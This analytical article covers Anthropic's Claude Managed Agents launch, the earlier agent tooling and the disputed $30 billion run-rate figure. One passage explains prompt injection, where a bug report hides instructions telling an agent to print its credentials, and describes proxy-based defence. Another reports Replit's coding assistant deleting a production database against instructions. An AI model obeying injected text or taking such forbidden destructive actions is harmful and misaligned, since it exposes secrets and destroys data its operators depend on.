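# Claude Managed Agents and Anthropic's enterprise strategy in 2026

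## What Anthropic sold to businesses before April 2026

Claude Managed Agents is a service that runs AI agents for businesses on computers that Anthropic operates. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude language models, launched it on 8 April 2026, two days after announcing that its annualized revenue had passed $30 billion. Businesses had been building agents on Claude well before then, using three earlier products: the Messages API, Claude Code and the Agent SDK. Each product handled some of the work, and with the new service Anthropic offered to take over most of what businesses still had to do themselves.

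### From a language model to an agent

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a short piece of text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. For Claude, a token is about 3.5 characters of English, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*, and Anthropic charges by the token. The model can take only a limited amount of text into account at one time, called its context window, and everything a task requires, including the instructions, has to fit inside it.

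A company might want an AI model to handle its bug reports, so that when a customer writes that logging in fails, a programmer has a proposed fix to review within minutes. A model that receives only the bug report can write a plausible explanation of what might be wrong. To propose a fix that works, it needs the code, a way to change it, and a way to test the change.

To set up tool calls, the company's programmers give the model a list of available operations (read a file, edit a file, run a command) and the inputs each one requires. The model can then output a structured request that names an operation and, say, a file. An ordinary program carries out the request and returns the result to the model as text. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* stresses, the model never runs anything itself.

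An agent is a language model that works towards a goal by choosing an action, reading the result and choosing again. Anthropic's guide to the agent loop gives an example similar to the bug-report case, in which the model is told to fix the failing tests for a login file. The model first requests a test run, and three tests fail. It then requests the contents of the login file and the test file. In the third round, it edits the code and has the tests run again, and all three pass. Its fourth output is a sentence reporting the fix, with no tool call, so the loop stops. A larger job, such as restructuring the whole login module, can take dozens of tool calls.

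The program that runs that loop is called a harness. It calls the model, passes on its tool calls, returns the results and decides what to drop or summarize when the conversation outgrows the context window. Because nobody has checked the agent's commands before they run, a careful company runs them in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with its own copy of the code, where a bad command can do little damage elsewhere.

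### The Messages API, Claude Code and the Agent SDK

Anthropic opened Claude to outside developers in 2023 through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Anthropic engineers Gagan Bhat and Isabella He recall in the company's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) that the API was deliberately simple, taking in tokens and returning tokens. The Messages API, the form that lasted, was in beta before the Claude 3 models appeared, according to AI Engineer's *Anthropic's Applied AI team on the Evolution of Agentic Surfaces* (2026), a summary of a talk by the same two engineers.

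One request and one answer were enough to summarize a document or sort a support ticket. A customer who wanted the bug-fixing agent had to write the harness and store the conversation, because the Messages API keeps no record between requests. Anthropic's *Messages examples* explains that developers send the full conversation each time. If the bug report and each later round of work added 5,000 tokens, the four requests in the login session would carry 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 tokens, or 50,000 in all, for a conversation only 20,000 tokens long. Anthropic can cache the repeated part, which lowers the price, but developers have to design the harness to take advantage of caching.

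Anthropic ran a few tools for these customers on its own servers, including web search and a code sandbox. When a request used only those tools, Anthropic also ran the loop, up to a fixed number of rounds. For some other common operations, such as editing files and running shell commands, it published standard tool definitions that it had trained Claude on, but the customer's program executed the operations. According to Anthropic's documentation, "the vast majority" of tool use involves tools that customers define and run themselves.

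Claude Code came out as a preview on 24 February 2025. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) described it that day as a command-line tool that could read and modify files and execute commands, and could therefore revise code and test it. The customer had to build almost nothing, since a programmer could open a terminal and paste in a bug report. Anthropic supplied the harness, the programmer's own computer supplied the files and the processing, and the programmer supervised, approving risky commands and stepping in when the work went wrong. This suited individual programmers but did not give a company a product feature that would handle ten thousand bug reports overnight.

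Developers wanted the same harness for their own applications, and Anthropic released it as a library. According to Morph's *Claude Agent SDK* (2026), a vendor's guide, the library appeared in mid-2025 as the Claude Code SDK (software development kit) and was renamed the Claude Agent SDK in September because it had proved useful for much more than coding. An early version of Anthropic's documentation included a complete bug-fixing agent in about ten lines of code. The developer writes the instruction "Find and fix the bug in auth.py" and permits three tools, which read files, edit files and run commands.

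The SDK can stop an agent after a set number of rounds or a set amount of spending. It can also hand part of a task to a subagent, which starts with a fresh conversation and returns only its final answer, so the main agent's context window fills more slowly. When the window is nearly full, the SDK replaces older exchanges with a summary. The summary may omit an instruction from early in the session, so Anthropic advises developers to keep lasting rules in a separate file that the SDK sends with every request.

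Customers still had to host all this themselves. Before Managed Agents launched, Anthropic's hosting guide recommended running the SDK in a sandboxed container, a packaged and partly isolated environment for running a program. It recommended about 1 GB of memory, 5 GB of disk and one processor for each running instance, and pointed to outside sandbox providers, including Modal, Cloudflare and E2B. The guide put the minimum price of a container at roughly five cents an hour, far less than the cost of the agent's tokens, so the expense of hosting was mostly engineers' time.

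### The work left before production

*Hosting your agent* (Tang and Sharma, 2026), an Anthropic tutorial, describes what changes when someone other than an agent's author needs to use it. The agent then has to run somewhere other than a laptop, stay up, preserve conversations across restarts and avoid leaking the key that gives access to Claude, each of which is a separate engineering job.

A container provides some isolation, but a company that serves many clients also has to keep them separate from one another. In a later, more detailed hosting guide, Anthropic warns that when several clients' agents share a container, they may read the same settings and memory files, exposing one client's information in another's session. To prevent this, the developer has to switch off several defaults and give each client a separate directory.

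The SDK writes its session records to the container's local disk, so they are lost when the container restarts or the work moves to another machine. A developer can have the SDK copy the transcripts to permanent storage, but the copy does not include the files the agent was working on. If the bug-fixing agent's container fails halfway through a repair, the developer may be able to recover the conversation but not the half-edited code.

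The agent also needs credentials, for instance to fetch the code and submit the correction. If the company leaves them in the sandbox, a stranger can file a bug report with hidden instructions for the agent to print them, an attack known as prompt injection. Anthropic advises keeping the credentials outside the sandbox and routing the agent's requests through a proxy, a program that adds them once a request has left the sandbox. The customer had to set up that proxy.

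The SDK gave developers more help with permissions. They could approve some tools in advance, block others and require a person's consent for the rest. When the harness refuses a tool call, the model receives a rejection message as the result and usually tries another approach. A permission check is weaker than a sandbox, though. Anthropic's security guidance illustrates this with deletion commands. The software asks for approval when it recognizes a command that would remove a critical directory, but only file system controls limit what the agent can write.

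Monitoring matters more for an agent than for most software because no one specifies the agent's steps in advance. The SDK could export records of the agent's activity to the customer's monitoring system. By default, these records left out prompt text and tool inputs, which a programmer would want when working out why the agent edited the wrong file.

When the model changes, part of the harness may need rebuilding. Bhat and He report that Anthropic's agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to rush to finish as the context window filled, even with room to spare, which the team called "context anxiety". The engineers added resets to the harness, which cleared the context and let the work continue. Claude Opus 4.5 did not rush in this way, so the resets only slowed the agent down and sometimes threw away context it could have used. Developers outside Anthropic have had similar problems. For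 *Measuring Agents in Production*, an academic study led from Berkeley, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams with agents in use or in pilots and found that a newer model could break a working agent. One team kept old models running alongside the new ones for that reason.

### Was infrastructure the main barrier?

Anthropic built its case for Managed Agents on this list. In *Agenti Claude gestiti* (2026), the Italian page of the launch announcement, Anthropic says a company needs "months of infrastructure work" before it ships anything its users can see. Bhat and He went further in June, writing that infrastructure is what separates a prototype from a production agent. The estimate of months is hard to check because the surveys of 2025 and 2026 asked about obstacles, not how long the work took. The larger claim, that infrastructure is what holds agents back, can be compared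 with practitioners' answers.

For *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, Anthropic and the research firm Material surveyed more than 500 technical leaders in the United States in late 2025. The most common obstacle was integration with existing systems, at 46 percent, followed by implementation costs at 43 percent and access to good data at 42 percent. Among small and mid-sized businesses, 51 percent struggled with employee resistance and training. The integration and cost figures probably include some infrastructure work, since connecting an agent to a company's systems involves credentials and permissions, but no hosting service fixes bad data or staff resistance.

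LangChain, a company that sells tools for building agents, collected 1,340 responses from practitioners in November and December 2025 for its *State of Agent Engineering*. About a third named the quality of the agents' work as the main barrier to production, which covered accuracy, consistency and keeping to company policy. Another 20 percent named slow responses. In companies with more than 2,000 employees, security came second, at 24.9 percent. Fewer respondents were concerned about cost than the year before. This may not conflict with Anthropic's 43 percent, because LangChain attributes the change to falling model prices, while implementation costs also include labor. Monitoring was on Anthropic's list, and 89 percent of LangChain's respondents already had some form of it, but only 52 percent systematically tested their agents on prepared tasks before release.

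The study by Pan and colleagues is the most useful check, because its authors were mostly academics and looked at systems with real users. It draws on interviews and on survey answers about 86 deployed agents. Thirty-eight percent of survey respondents ranked "core technical performance" as their top priority, against 17 percent for compliance and 3 percent for governance. Core technical performance includes scalability as well as reliability and robustness, so it covers a little of the hosting problem too. Interviewees repeatedly described a lack of good tests, errors that multiplied as tasks became more complex, and old systems whose security and compliance rules limited what the agent could do. Seventeen of the 20 teams interviewed had built their own agent software directly on a model's API. Some found the basic loop simple to write, and others needed a closer fit with their internal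 systems than a ready-made framework allowed.

These results are weak evidence against Anthropic. More than half of LangChain's respondents, and every team in the Berkeley analysis, already had an agent in production or at least in a pilot, so they had got past the infrastructure work. The Berkeley figures would leave out a company that gave up after three months of work on sandboxes and credentials, which is the kind of company Anthropic had in mind.

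Other vendors' surveys partly support Anthropic. Docker's *The State of Agentic AI Report*, which deliberately sampled technical staff, found that security and complexity were the top barriers. DataRobot's *The Unmet AI Needs Survey 2026* covered 413 practitioners and leaders in highly regulated industries. It lists infrastructure as a barrier, along with security, cost control, governance and dependence on one vendor, and found that 94% of the organizations had operating problems after deployment. Docker sells container software and DataRobot sells a platform for running AI, so both had a commercial interest in these answers, as Anthropic did.

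The agents also had reliability problems that better hosting alone would not have fixed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports that models released over a 24-month period became clearly more accurate but only slightly more reliable. It defines reliability as behaving consistently and predictably, remaining stable when conditions vary, and limiting the damage when something fails. One of its examples is Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

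That example also shows why infrastructure and reliability are hard to separate. An agent without the credentials to alter the production database could not have deleted it, whatever the model did. Pan and colleagues found teams applying this principle by giving agents read-only access, checking changes in a sandbox before release and copying each user's access rights. In their survey, 68 percent of agents ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. These controls limit the damage if the proposed bug fix is wrong, but they do not make the fix correct. On balance, Anthropic described real work accurately but overstated its importance relative to other obstacles. The quality of the agents' output probably held back more projects than hosting did, at least among companies that got as far as a working prototype.

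### Two ways to buy Claude

A business could buy any of this directly from Anthropic. It opened an account, received a key, sent its requests to Anthropic's servers and paid Anthropic for the tokens. It could also get Claude through a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, TestingCatalog reported that the model was available on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI, the two providers' marketplaces for AI models, as well as through Anthropic's own plans. By early 2026, Anthropic's documentation also listed Microsoft Foundry. A company that already kept its data and applications with one of these providers could add Claude there without taking on a new supplier.

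The Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk used Claude Code on Amazon Bedrock to build NovoScribe, a system that drafts regulatory documents with Claude models. Anthropic reports that the time needed to produce a clinical study's documentation fell from more than ten weeks to ten minutes.

For an agent built on the SDK, it made little technical difference whether the customer bought Claude from Anthropic or a cloud provider. In both cases, the harness ran on machines the customer controlled and sent its model requests to the seller. With Managed Agents, Anthropic ran the harness and launched the product on its own platform.

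## The $30 billion revenue figure of 6 April 2026 and what it measures

Anthropic (2026) first reported the figure on 6 April, in an announcement of a computer chip supply agreement with Google and the chip designer Broadcom. It said its "run-rate revenue" had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. It also said that more than 1,000 business customers were each spending over $1 million a year at their current pace, up from the more than 500 it had reported in February.

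The $30 billion figure is run-rate revenue, meaning what Anthropic would take in over a year if customers kept spending at the rate of the latest few weeks. Its actual revenue from the start of 2025 through March 2026 was about $9.3 billion, according to prospectus figures in *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra.

### The formula

The April announcement did not explain the calculation. On 29 May Willison (2026) collected the company's run-rate figures on his blog and assumed the usual method, which is to multiply the latest month by 12. Two days later Willison posted a more exact description from Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, who had it from an unnamed person familiar with the matter. Anthropic treats its sales as two streams, one from customers who pay for what they use and one from subscribers, and annualizes each separately:

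run-rate revenue = 13 × (usage charges over the last 28 days) + 12 × (one month of subscription fees)

The leak was accurate. In November Anthropic amended its S-1, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public, and *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the amendment contained the same formula.

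Thirteen periods of 28 days make 364 days, almost a year. Each period also contains four of each weekday, which probably matters to a company whose customers mostly use the product at work.

Sacra puts usage charges at 79 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, with subscriptions making up the rest. If the same split held in April, a run rate of $30 billion would include $23.7 billion from usage (about $1.82 billion in four weeks, multiplied by 13) and $6.3 billion from subscriptions (about $525 million in a month, multiplied by 12).

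Because the run rate multiplies four weeks of revenue by 13, an extra $100 million of usage in those weeks raises it by $1.3 billion, even if the customer never spends that much again. Willison repeats a story from the news site Axios, in which an unnamed consultant said a client had spent half a billion dollars in one month because it had set no limits on its employees' use of Claude. Willison multiplied that by 12 and got $6 billion, a fifth of the April figure. If the story is true, one customer's mistake briefly added billions of dollars to a number that investors were treating as a measure of demand. However, the story is thinly sourced, and nobody has said which month it concerns.

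Anthropic also used annualized spending to count its million-dollar customers. A company that began spending $90,000 a month in March would qualify in April, after paying Anthropic perhaps $100,000 in total. The prospectus applied a stricter test, counting customers by what they had spent over the previous 12 months. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports that more than 1,900 customers had reached $1 million on that basis by 30 September. The increase from 1,000 in April to 1,900 in September therefore understates the growth, because many of the April customers would have failed the September test.

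### Why "recurring" is the wrong word

Journalists and analysts often called the figure annual recurring revenue, or ARR. Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* used the term but complained that private companies' methods for calculating it were opaque. The term comes from subscription software. A customer paying $100 a month will pay $1,200 over the year unless it cancels, so the seller can reasonably count the $1,200 as recurring revenue.

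A customer on usage billing has usually promised much less. It pays for the tokens its programs consume, and the payments stop if it switches off an agent or moves the work to a competitor's model. The headline of *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) states that Anthropic's customers "can walk at any time". Some do sign contracts. Sacra gives Anthropic's contracted but not yet recorded revenue as $13.8 billion on 30 September, when the run rate was about $71 billion, so the contracts covered the equivalent of roughly ten weeks of sales at that pace.

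Even customers who stay may pay less. Anthropic estimated that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Ehsan notes that Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that holidays can affect the run rate, and that the run rate can include revenue from customers later found to have broken the usage rules. Anthropic estimates that those customers accounted for 5 to 7 percent of revenue in 2026.

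So far, though, customers had been spending more. Sacra reports net revenue retention of about 900 percent. This measure compares a group of customers' current spending with the same group's spending a year earlier, so the group's spending had grown roughly ninefold, even after accounting for customers who left. Agents help explain this growth because each step they take uses more tokens, so a company can multiply its bill without hiring anyone or buying new subscriptions. It can reduce the bill just as easily. Anthropic's own term, "run-rate revenue", is the better one because it implies nothing about what customers will spend in the future.

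### Checking the figure against the prospectus

When Anthropic published the $30 billion figure, outsiders had little to check it against. Willison mentions that the writer Ed Zitron was extremely skeptical. In May, Willison himself thought the numbers were probably sound, because Anthropic had included similar figures in its fundraising announcements. He argued that lying to investors who had just put in $65 billion would be securities fraud, and that the real figures would come out anyway when the company filed to go public.

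Figures from Anthropic's S-1, published in October, show revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, including $11.6 billion in the second quarter (Nolan, 2026). That leaves about $4.7 billion for January to March, in line with the $4.73 billion that Fortune (2026) had reported from leaked documents in August.

A rough check is to compare the April figure with the $14 billion run rate that Anthropic announced on 12 February. If March revenue was $2.5 billion, one twelfth of $30 billion, then January and February revenue must have totalled $2.23 billion. That is an average of about $1.1 billion a month, or $13.4 billion a year, which is consistent with the February announcement. A badly inflated April figure would not have been. If March revenue had been only $1.67 billion, a pace of $20 billion a year, the first two months would have had to average more than $1.5 billion each, a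 pace of over $18 billion a year and well above what Anthropic reported in the middle of that period.

The assumption slightly overstates March sales. A figure published on 6 April probably covered the four weeks up to the first days of April, and sales were rising fast enough for a few days to matter. The technology news site The Information reported a run rate of $19 billion at the end of February. February 2026 had 28 days, so that rate implies sales of about $1.5 billion for the month. If March had brought in $2.5 billion, only $0.7 billion would remain for January, less than December's pace. A March total of $2.2 billion to $2.4 billion fits all the figures better, with the run rate passing $30 billion at the end of the month or in early April.

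The other quarters can be compared in a similar way. Four times a quarter's revenue should be close to the run rate around the middle of that quarter, or a little later, since the formula is based on the previous four weeks. The figure below for the fourth quarter of 2025 is the full year's revenue minus the revenue for the first nine months, using Sacra's figures for both.

| Quarter | Revenue | Revenue × 4 | Run rates around that time |
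|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | $2.04 billion | $8.2 billion | about $9 billion at the end of December |
| January to March 2026 | $4.73 billion | $18.9 billion | $14 billion on 12 February, $19 billion at the end of February |
| April to June 2026 | $11.56 billion | $46.2 billion | over $30 billion on 6 April, over $47 billion in May |
| July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | $67.8 billion | $65 billion at the end of July, about $71 billion at the end of September |

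The two columns match closely in every row. This shows that the figures are consistent but doesn't prove they are accurate, because both columns come from Anthropic's own records and the company says in the prospectus that no outside party has verified the run rate. But the quarterly figures carry legal liability, and a company that had invented its run rates would have struggled to produce quarterly accounts that agreed with all of them.

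### How far a run rate can mislead

An accurate run rate can still mislead readers about a company's revenue for the year. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of about $9 billion, but its revenue for the year was nearly $4.6 billion, about half that, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) reported from the prospectus. The gap came from growth during the year. The run rate was $1 billion in December 2024, according to Patience's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). A steady climb from $1 billion to $9 billion averages $5 billion over the year, close to the actual total.

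As a forecast of revenue over the 12 months from April 2026, $30 billion would have been much too low, because Anthropic recorded $28.5 billion in just the six months from April to September.

Revenue growth slowed from about 144 percent between the first and second quarters to about 47 percent between the second and third. Bloomberg first reported a preliminary third-quarter figure of $16.8 billion, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, called "not good growth" by the company's standards. The amended prospectus revised it to $17.0 billion. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, blamed a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with OpenAI's, and mentioned claims that usage dips in the summer. Both explanations depend on customers being able to cut their usage from month to month.

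The run rate jumped again, from about $71 billion at the end of September to about $81 billion on 31 October. Ehsan, who calculated the September figure, points out that one strong month can produce such a jump and that the gain may not last. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply.

### The "80-fold" remark

According to the investment firm InterCapital, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave CNBC a much larger growth figure, saying the business had grown "80-fold" in the first quarter of 2026.

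Revenue did not grow 80-fold. The run rate rose about 3.3-fold, from $9 billion at the end of December to $30 billion on 6 April, whereas an 80-fold rise would have taken it to $720 billion. First-quarter revenue was about 2.3 times that of the previous quarter. Year-on-year growth was also well below 80-fold, since The Information put the run rate at the end of February at about 14 times its level 12 months earlier.

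Amodei was most likely expressing one quarter's growth as an annual rate. A business that triples every quarter grows 81-fold in a year, and tripling $9 billion gives $27 billion, a reasonable estimate of Anthropic's run rate in late March. If so, the 80-fold figure combines three months of actual growth with nine months of extrapolation. He may instead have been talking about usage, not revenue. InterCapital's version, which puts the whole increase in a single quarter, cannot be true of sales.

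### Was Anthropic ahead of OpenAI?

Reporters and investors compare Anthropic most often with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The Information reported that OpenAI's run rate reached $25 billion in February, when Anthropic's was $19 billion. The $30 billion that Anthropic announced in April was higher than OpenAI's most recent reported figure, but that figure was more than a month old.

OpenAI annualizes its revenue by multiplying four weeks' total by 13, according to The Information. Anthropic does the same, except that it multiplies a month of subscription revenue by 12. Augment Pulse, citing The Information, gives OpenAI's first-quarter revenue as roughly $5.7 billion, about $1 billion more than Anthropic's. Anthropic still had a higher run rate in early April because it was growing faster.

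OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, accused Anthropic of an "inflated" run rate in a memo to employees on Sunday 12 April, Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026) reported. She put the overstatement at about $8 billion, according to Gizmodo, which would reduce the $30 billion figure to about $22 billion.

Her complaint was about sales through cloud providers. Suppose a customer buys $100 of Claude through Amazon and Amazon keeps $15 (the real shares are not public). Anthropic records $100 of revenue and $15 of expenses, which is called gross accounting. Under net accounting, it would record $85 of revenue and no expense. Both methods leave a profit of $85 before Anthropic's other costs, but gross accounting produces a higher revenue figure.

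US accounting rules allow both methods. The choice depends on which party is the principal in the sale, meaning the one that controls the product and is responsible for delivering it. The other party is an agent, or middleman. Anthropic responds that it is the principal and the cloud providers are its sales channels, so the full price is its revenue. OpenAI takes the opposite view of its own sales through Microsoft. Patience estimates that OpenAI records about 20 cents for each dollar a customer spends through Microsoft. In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), the accounting professor Francine McKenna says that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their contracts and on what they argue to the regulator.

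Dresser was right that the methods differ, but her $8 billion estimate of the overstatement looks too high. Nolan reports from the prospectus that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If the proportion was similar in April, cloud sales made up less than $15 billion of the $30 billion, and the providers would have needed to keep more than half of that for the overstatement to reach $8 billion. Shares that large exist, as OpenAI's arrangement with Microsoft shows. But a source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that net accounting would lower its revenue by only 6 to 10 percent, which implies that the providers keep roughly an eighth to a fifth of each sale. The source is anonymous and may be sympathetic to Anthropic, while Dresser worked for a competitor and was writing to rally its staff. Morningstar was also not persuaded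 that OpenAI's own figures met the public-company standard she claimed for them.

The difference mattered in April because the two companies were close. Subtracting 10 percent from $30 billion leaves $27 billion, which is still above OpenAI's February figure, but subtracting Dresser's $8 billion leaves $22 billion, which is below it. By late summer the choice of method no longer affected which company was ahead. Anthropic had reached $65 billion at the end of July and OpenAI $40 billion in August, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). In its later article on the two companies' accounting, Axios calculated that Anthropic would be $19 billion to $21 billion ahead even on a net basis.

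The close match between run rates and quarterly revenue does not help settle this argument. Patience expected the prospectus to show a conspicuous gap between the two, reasoning that the run rate included the cloud providers' share. There is hardly any gap, which suggests that Anthropic counts the full price in both. If the April figure should have been lower for this reason, the quarterly figures should be lower too. Sales on Anthropic's own platform, including those of Managed Agents, are unaffected because no cloud provider takes a share of them.

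## The launch of 8 April 2026: offer, price and reported results

On 8 April 2026, Anthropic released Managed Agents as a public beta on its Claude Platform. Developers could start using it that day, though Anthropic could change how it worked. The company still called it a beta at the end of September.

### What customers got and what they still supplied

A company that wanted an agent to fix bugs overnight could now use Anthropic's harness and sandbox. Anthropic also handled the agent's credentials and recorded each step for programmers to inspect afterwards. A session could run for hours and kept its progress if the connection dropped.

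Customers still had to decide what the agent should do. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches Claude Managed Agents to speed up AI agent development* (2026), a developer describes the task, lists the tools the agent may use and sets rules, such as whether the agent needs a person's permission to use a tool. The developer can also choose the software in the sandbox, such as a browser. The company in the bug-fixing example would still have to connect the agent to its code, decide who approves a fix and check whether the fixes are good. Integration and quality were the obstacles practitioners had named most often in the surveys, and the new service left much of that work with the customer.

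Two of the more ambitious features were only in research preview, so customers had to apply for access. One let an agent start and direct other agents, so that they could work on parts of a large job at the same time. The other let the customer describe a successful result, and Claude checked its work against the description and tried again until it matched. Tarre (2026) listed the same two previews three days after the launch, in *Anthropic launches Claude Managed Agents in public beta*.

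Anthropic has since revised the announcement. The later version, Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents*, still refers to "today's launch", but its new opening paragraph includes memory and scheduled runs in the product, neither of which was on the original list of features. Memory, which lets an agent keep what it learned in earlier sessions, reached public beta on 23 April, according to Agentic AI's developer guide, *Claude Managed Agents*. Notion's statement in the original announcement praised the service's handling of memory, so some launch customers probably had it early. The price and speed claims are the same in both versions.

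### The price of a session

Customers pay the normal rate for every token an agent uses, plus $0.08 for each hour a session runs. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, the company measures running time to the millisecond and excludes time a session spends waiting for a person's reply or approval. If the bug-fixing agent works for 20 minutes and then waits all night for a programmer to approve the fix, the runtime charge is less than three cents.

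Web searches cost an extra $10 per thousand. Anthropic halves token prices for work that customers submit in batches and can wait for, but it offers no batch mode for Managed Agents sessions. A company that moved a job such as summarizing 10,000 documents from batches to Managed Agents would pay twice as much for the same tokens, which could easily add more to the bill than the hourly fee.

Anthropic's example is a one-hour coding session on Claude Opus 5.5, at November 2026 prices of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. The agent reads 50,000 tokens ($0.20) and writes 15,000 ($0.30), and the $0.08 charge for the hour brings the total to $0.58. If 40,000 of the input tokens come from the cache, where Opus 5.5 tokens cost a twentieth of the usual price, the total falls to about $0.43.

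That is a very light hour of work. The login repair described earlier sent 50,000 tokens in four requests. Suppose an agent makes 60 requests in an hour, each adding 2,000 tokens to the conversation, and writes 500 tokens in reply to each. The conversation ends at 120,000 tokens, but each request resends everything before it, so the agent sends 3.66 million tokens in total. With caching, 3.54 million of those cost $0.20 per million, or $0.71. The 120,000 new tokens cost $5 per million because they have to be written to the cache, adding $0.60. The 30,000 output tokens add another $0.60.

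| One-hour session on Opus 5.5 | Tokens | Runtime | Total | Runtime share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's example, no caching | $0.50 | $0.08 | $0.58 | 14% |
| Anthropic's example, with caching | $0.35 | $0.08 | $0.43 | 19% |
| 60 requests, with caching | $1.91 | $0.08 | $1.99 | 4% |
| 60 requests, no caching | $15.24 | $0.08 | $15.32 | 0.5% |

The heavier session is probably closer to normal use, judging by Anthropic's figures for Claude Code. Anthropic says business customers spend an average of about $13 per developer for each day of use, all of it on tokens. Eight hours of Managed Agents runtime would add 64 cents.

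The runtime fee takes a larger share of a session's cost as tokens get cheaper. In the October version of Anthropic's *Pricing*, the same light session ran on Claude Opus 5 and cost about $0.71 without caching. Runtime was 11 percent of the cost, compared with 14 percent with Opus 5.5. But customers may also use more tokens when they are cheaper, as Anthropic's customers had been doing all year.

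### Why the hourly fee is so low

At $0.08 an hour, Anthropic could not build much of a business on the fee alone. To earn 1 percent of a $30 billion run rate, or $300 million a year, it would have to sell 3.75 billion session-hours:

$300,000,000 ÷ $0.08 = 3,750,000,000 hours

A year has 8,760 hours, so about 428,000 sessions would have to be running at all times. claudekit, a third-party guide to the early documentation, lists a limit of 300 creation requests a minute for each organization. A customer that used its whole allowance to start one-hour sessions would have 18,000 running at once, so Anthropic would need about 24 such customers to reach that total.

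Those sessions would bring in far more from tokens. Token sales would be about $1.9 billion if every session resembled Anthropic's light example without caching, and about $7.2 billion if every session resembled the 60-request session with caching.

Judging by the prices, Anthropic probably wanted the service to increase token use and keep customers, and cared much less about income from hosting, though it did not describe its aim that way at the launch. The service runs only Claude models, so customers also pay for Claude tokens whenever a session is busy. Customers with agents and session records on Anthropic's platform also have more to move if they want to leave. That would be valuable to Anthropic, because its customers mostly pay by usage and can stop at any time.

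In a launch report carried by the Brazilian site Ubirata Online, Angela Jiang, Anthropic's head of product for the Claude Platform, said there was a notable gap between what the models could do and what businesses used them for. In the same report, she said the platform had produced most of Anthropic's recent revenue growth. If businesses were leaving much of Claude's ability unused, hosting that made agents easier to deploy would sell more of it.

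Anthropic later made the service cheaper to try. According to its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*, some subscriptions included monthly credits from 7 October that customers could spend on Managed Agents as well as on the API.

Anthropic does not necessarily lose money on hosting. It charges $0.05 an hour for its separate code sandbox after a free allowance, and its earlier hosting guide listed roughly the same minimum price for a container. The extra three cents an hour for Managed Agents may well cover the cost of running the harness and storing the session. Customers also cannot infer much from a low beta price about what they will pay later.

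### What "10x faster" rests on

The announcement's title promised that customers would "get to production 10x faster", and the text said teams were already shipping at that speed. It also said the service cut the time from prototype to launch from months to days, while SiliconANGLE reported the company's claim as months to weeks. These claims imply different speedups. For example, going from three months to two weeks is about a sixfold improvement, and going from three months to three days is about thirtyfold.

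Anthropic supported the headline with statements from customers. The best known were the workplace software companies Notion, Asana and Atlassian; the Japanese internet group Rakuten; Sentry, which helps programmers find errors in their software; and Vibecode, whose users create apps by describing them.

| Customer | Speaker | Claim about speed |
|---|---|---|
| Notion | Eric Liu, product manager | None |
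| Rakuten | Yusuke Kaji, general manager of AI for business | Deploys each specialist agent within a week |
| Asana | Amritansh Raghav, chief technology officer | Development "dramatically accelerated" |
| Vibecode | Ansh Nanda, cofounder | Users can set up the infrastructure at least 10 times faster |
| Sentry | Indragie Karunaratne, senior director of engineering | Built the first integration in weeks, not months |
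| Atlassian | Sanchan Saxena, head of product for its teamwork software | Can build agents in weeks, not months |

Only Vibecode's statement contains the number ten, and it concerns the time needed to set up infrastructure, which is a much smaller claim than finishing a product ten times faster. Notion was still testing its integration privately. Rakuten gave a time but nothing to compare it with. In Anthropic's later *Q&A*, Kaji says the company sees value in "accomplishing things in a week rather than a year", which sounds more like an ambition than a measurement.

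Two less prominent customers gave figures for development time. Javed Qadrud-Din, chief technology officer of a company whose system answers questions from its users' documents and correspondence, said the service had cut development time tenfold. He said his team no longer had to predict every question and build a tool for it, because the agent could write the code it needed during the session. Much of that saving comes from letting a model write and run code, which Anthropic had already offered through the Messages API. John Han, cofounder of a company that built a meeting-preparation agent, reported a threefold improvement in development time.

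A hosting service can save at most the time a project spends on infrastructure. If that is half the total, removing all of it makes the project twice as fast. A threefold gain requires infrastructure to take two thirds of the time, and a tenfold gain requires 90 percent. Infrastructure may take that large a share for a team that only has to host a working prototype, but this is much less likely for a company that still has to connect old systems and test the agent's answers.

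None of the customers described a measured comparison of similar teams building the same agent with and without the service. They also did not give the size of their teams, their start dates or what they counted as finished. The "months" they cited are their estimates of work they did not do. It is unclear from the announcement whether the alternative was building everything from scratch or using the Agent SDK with a rented sandbox, which would have been quicker.

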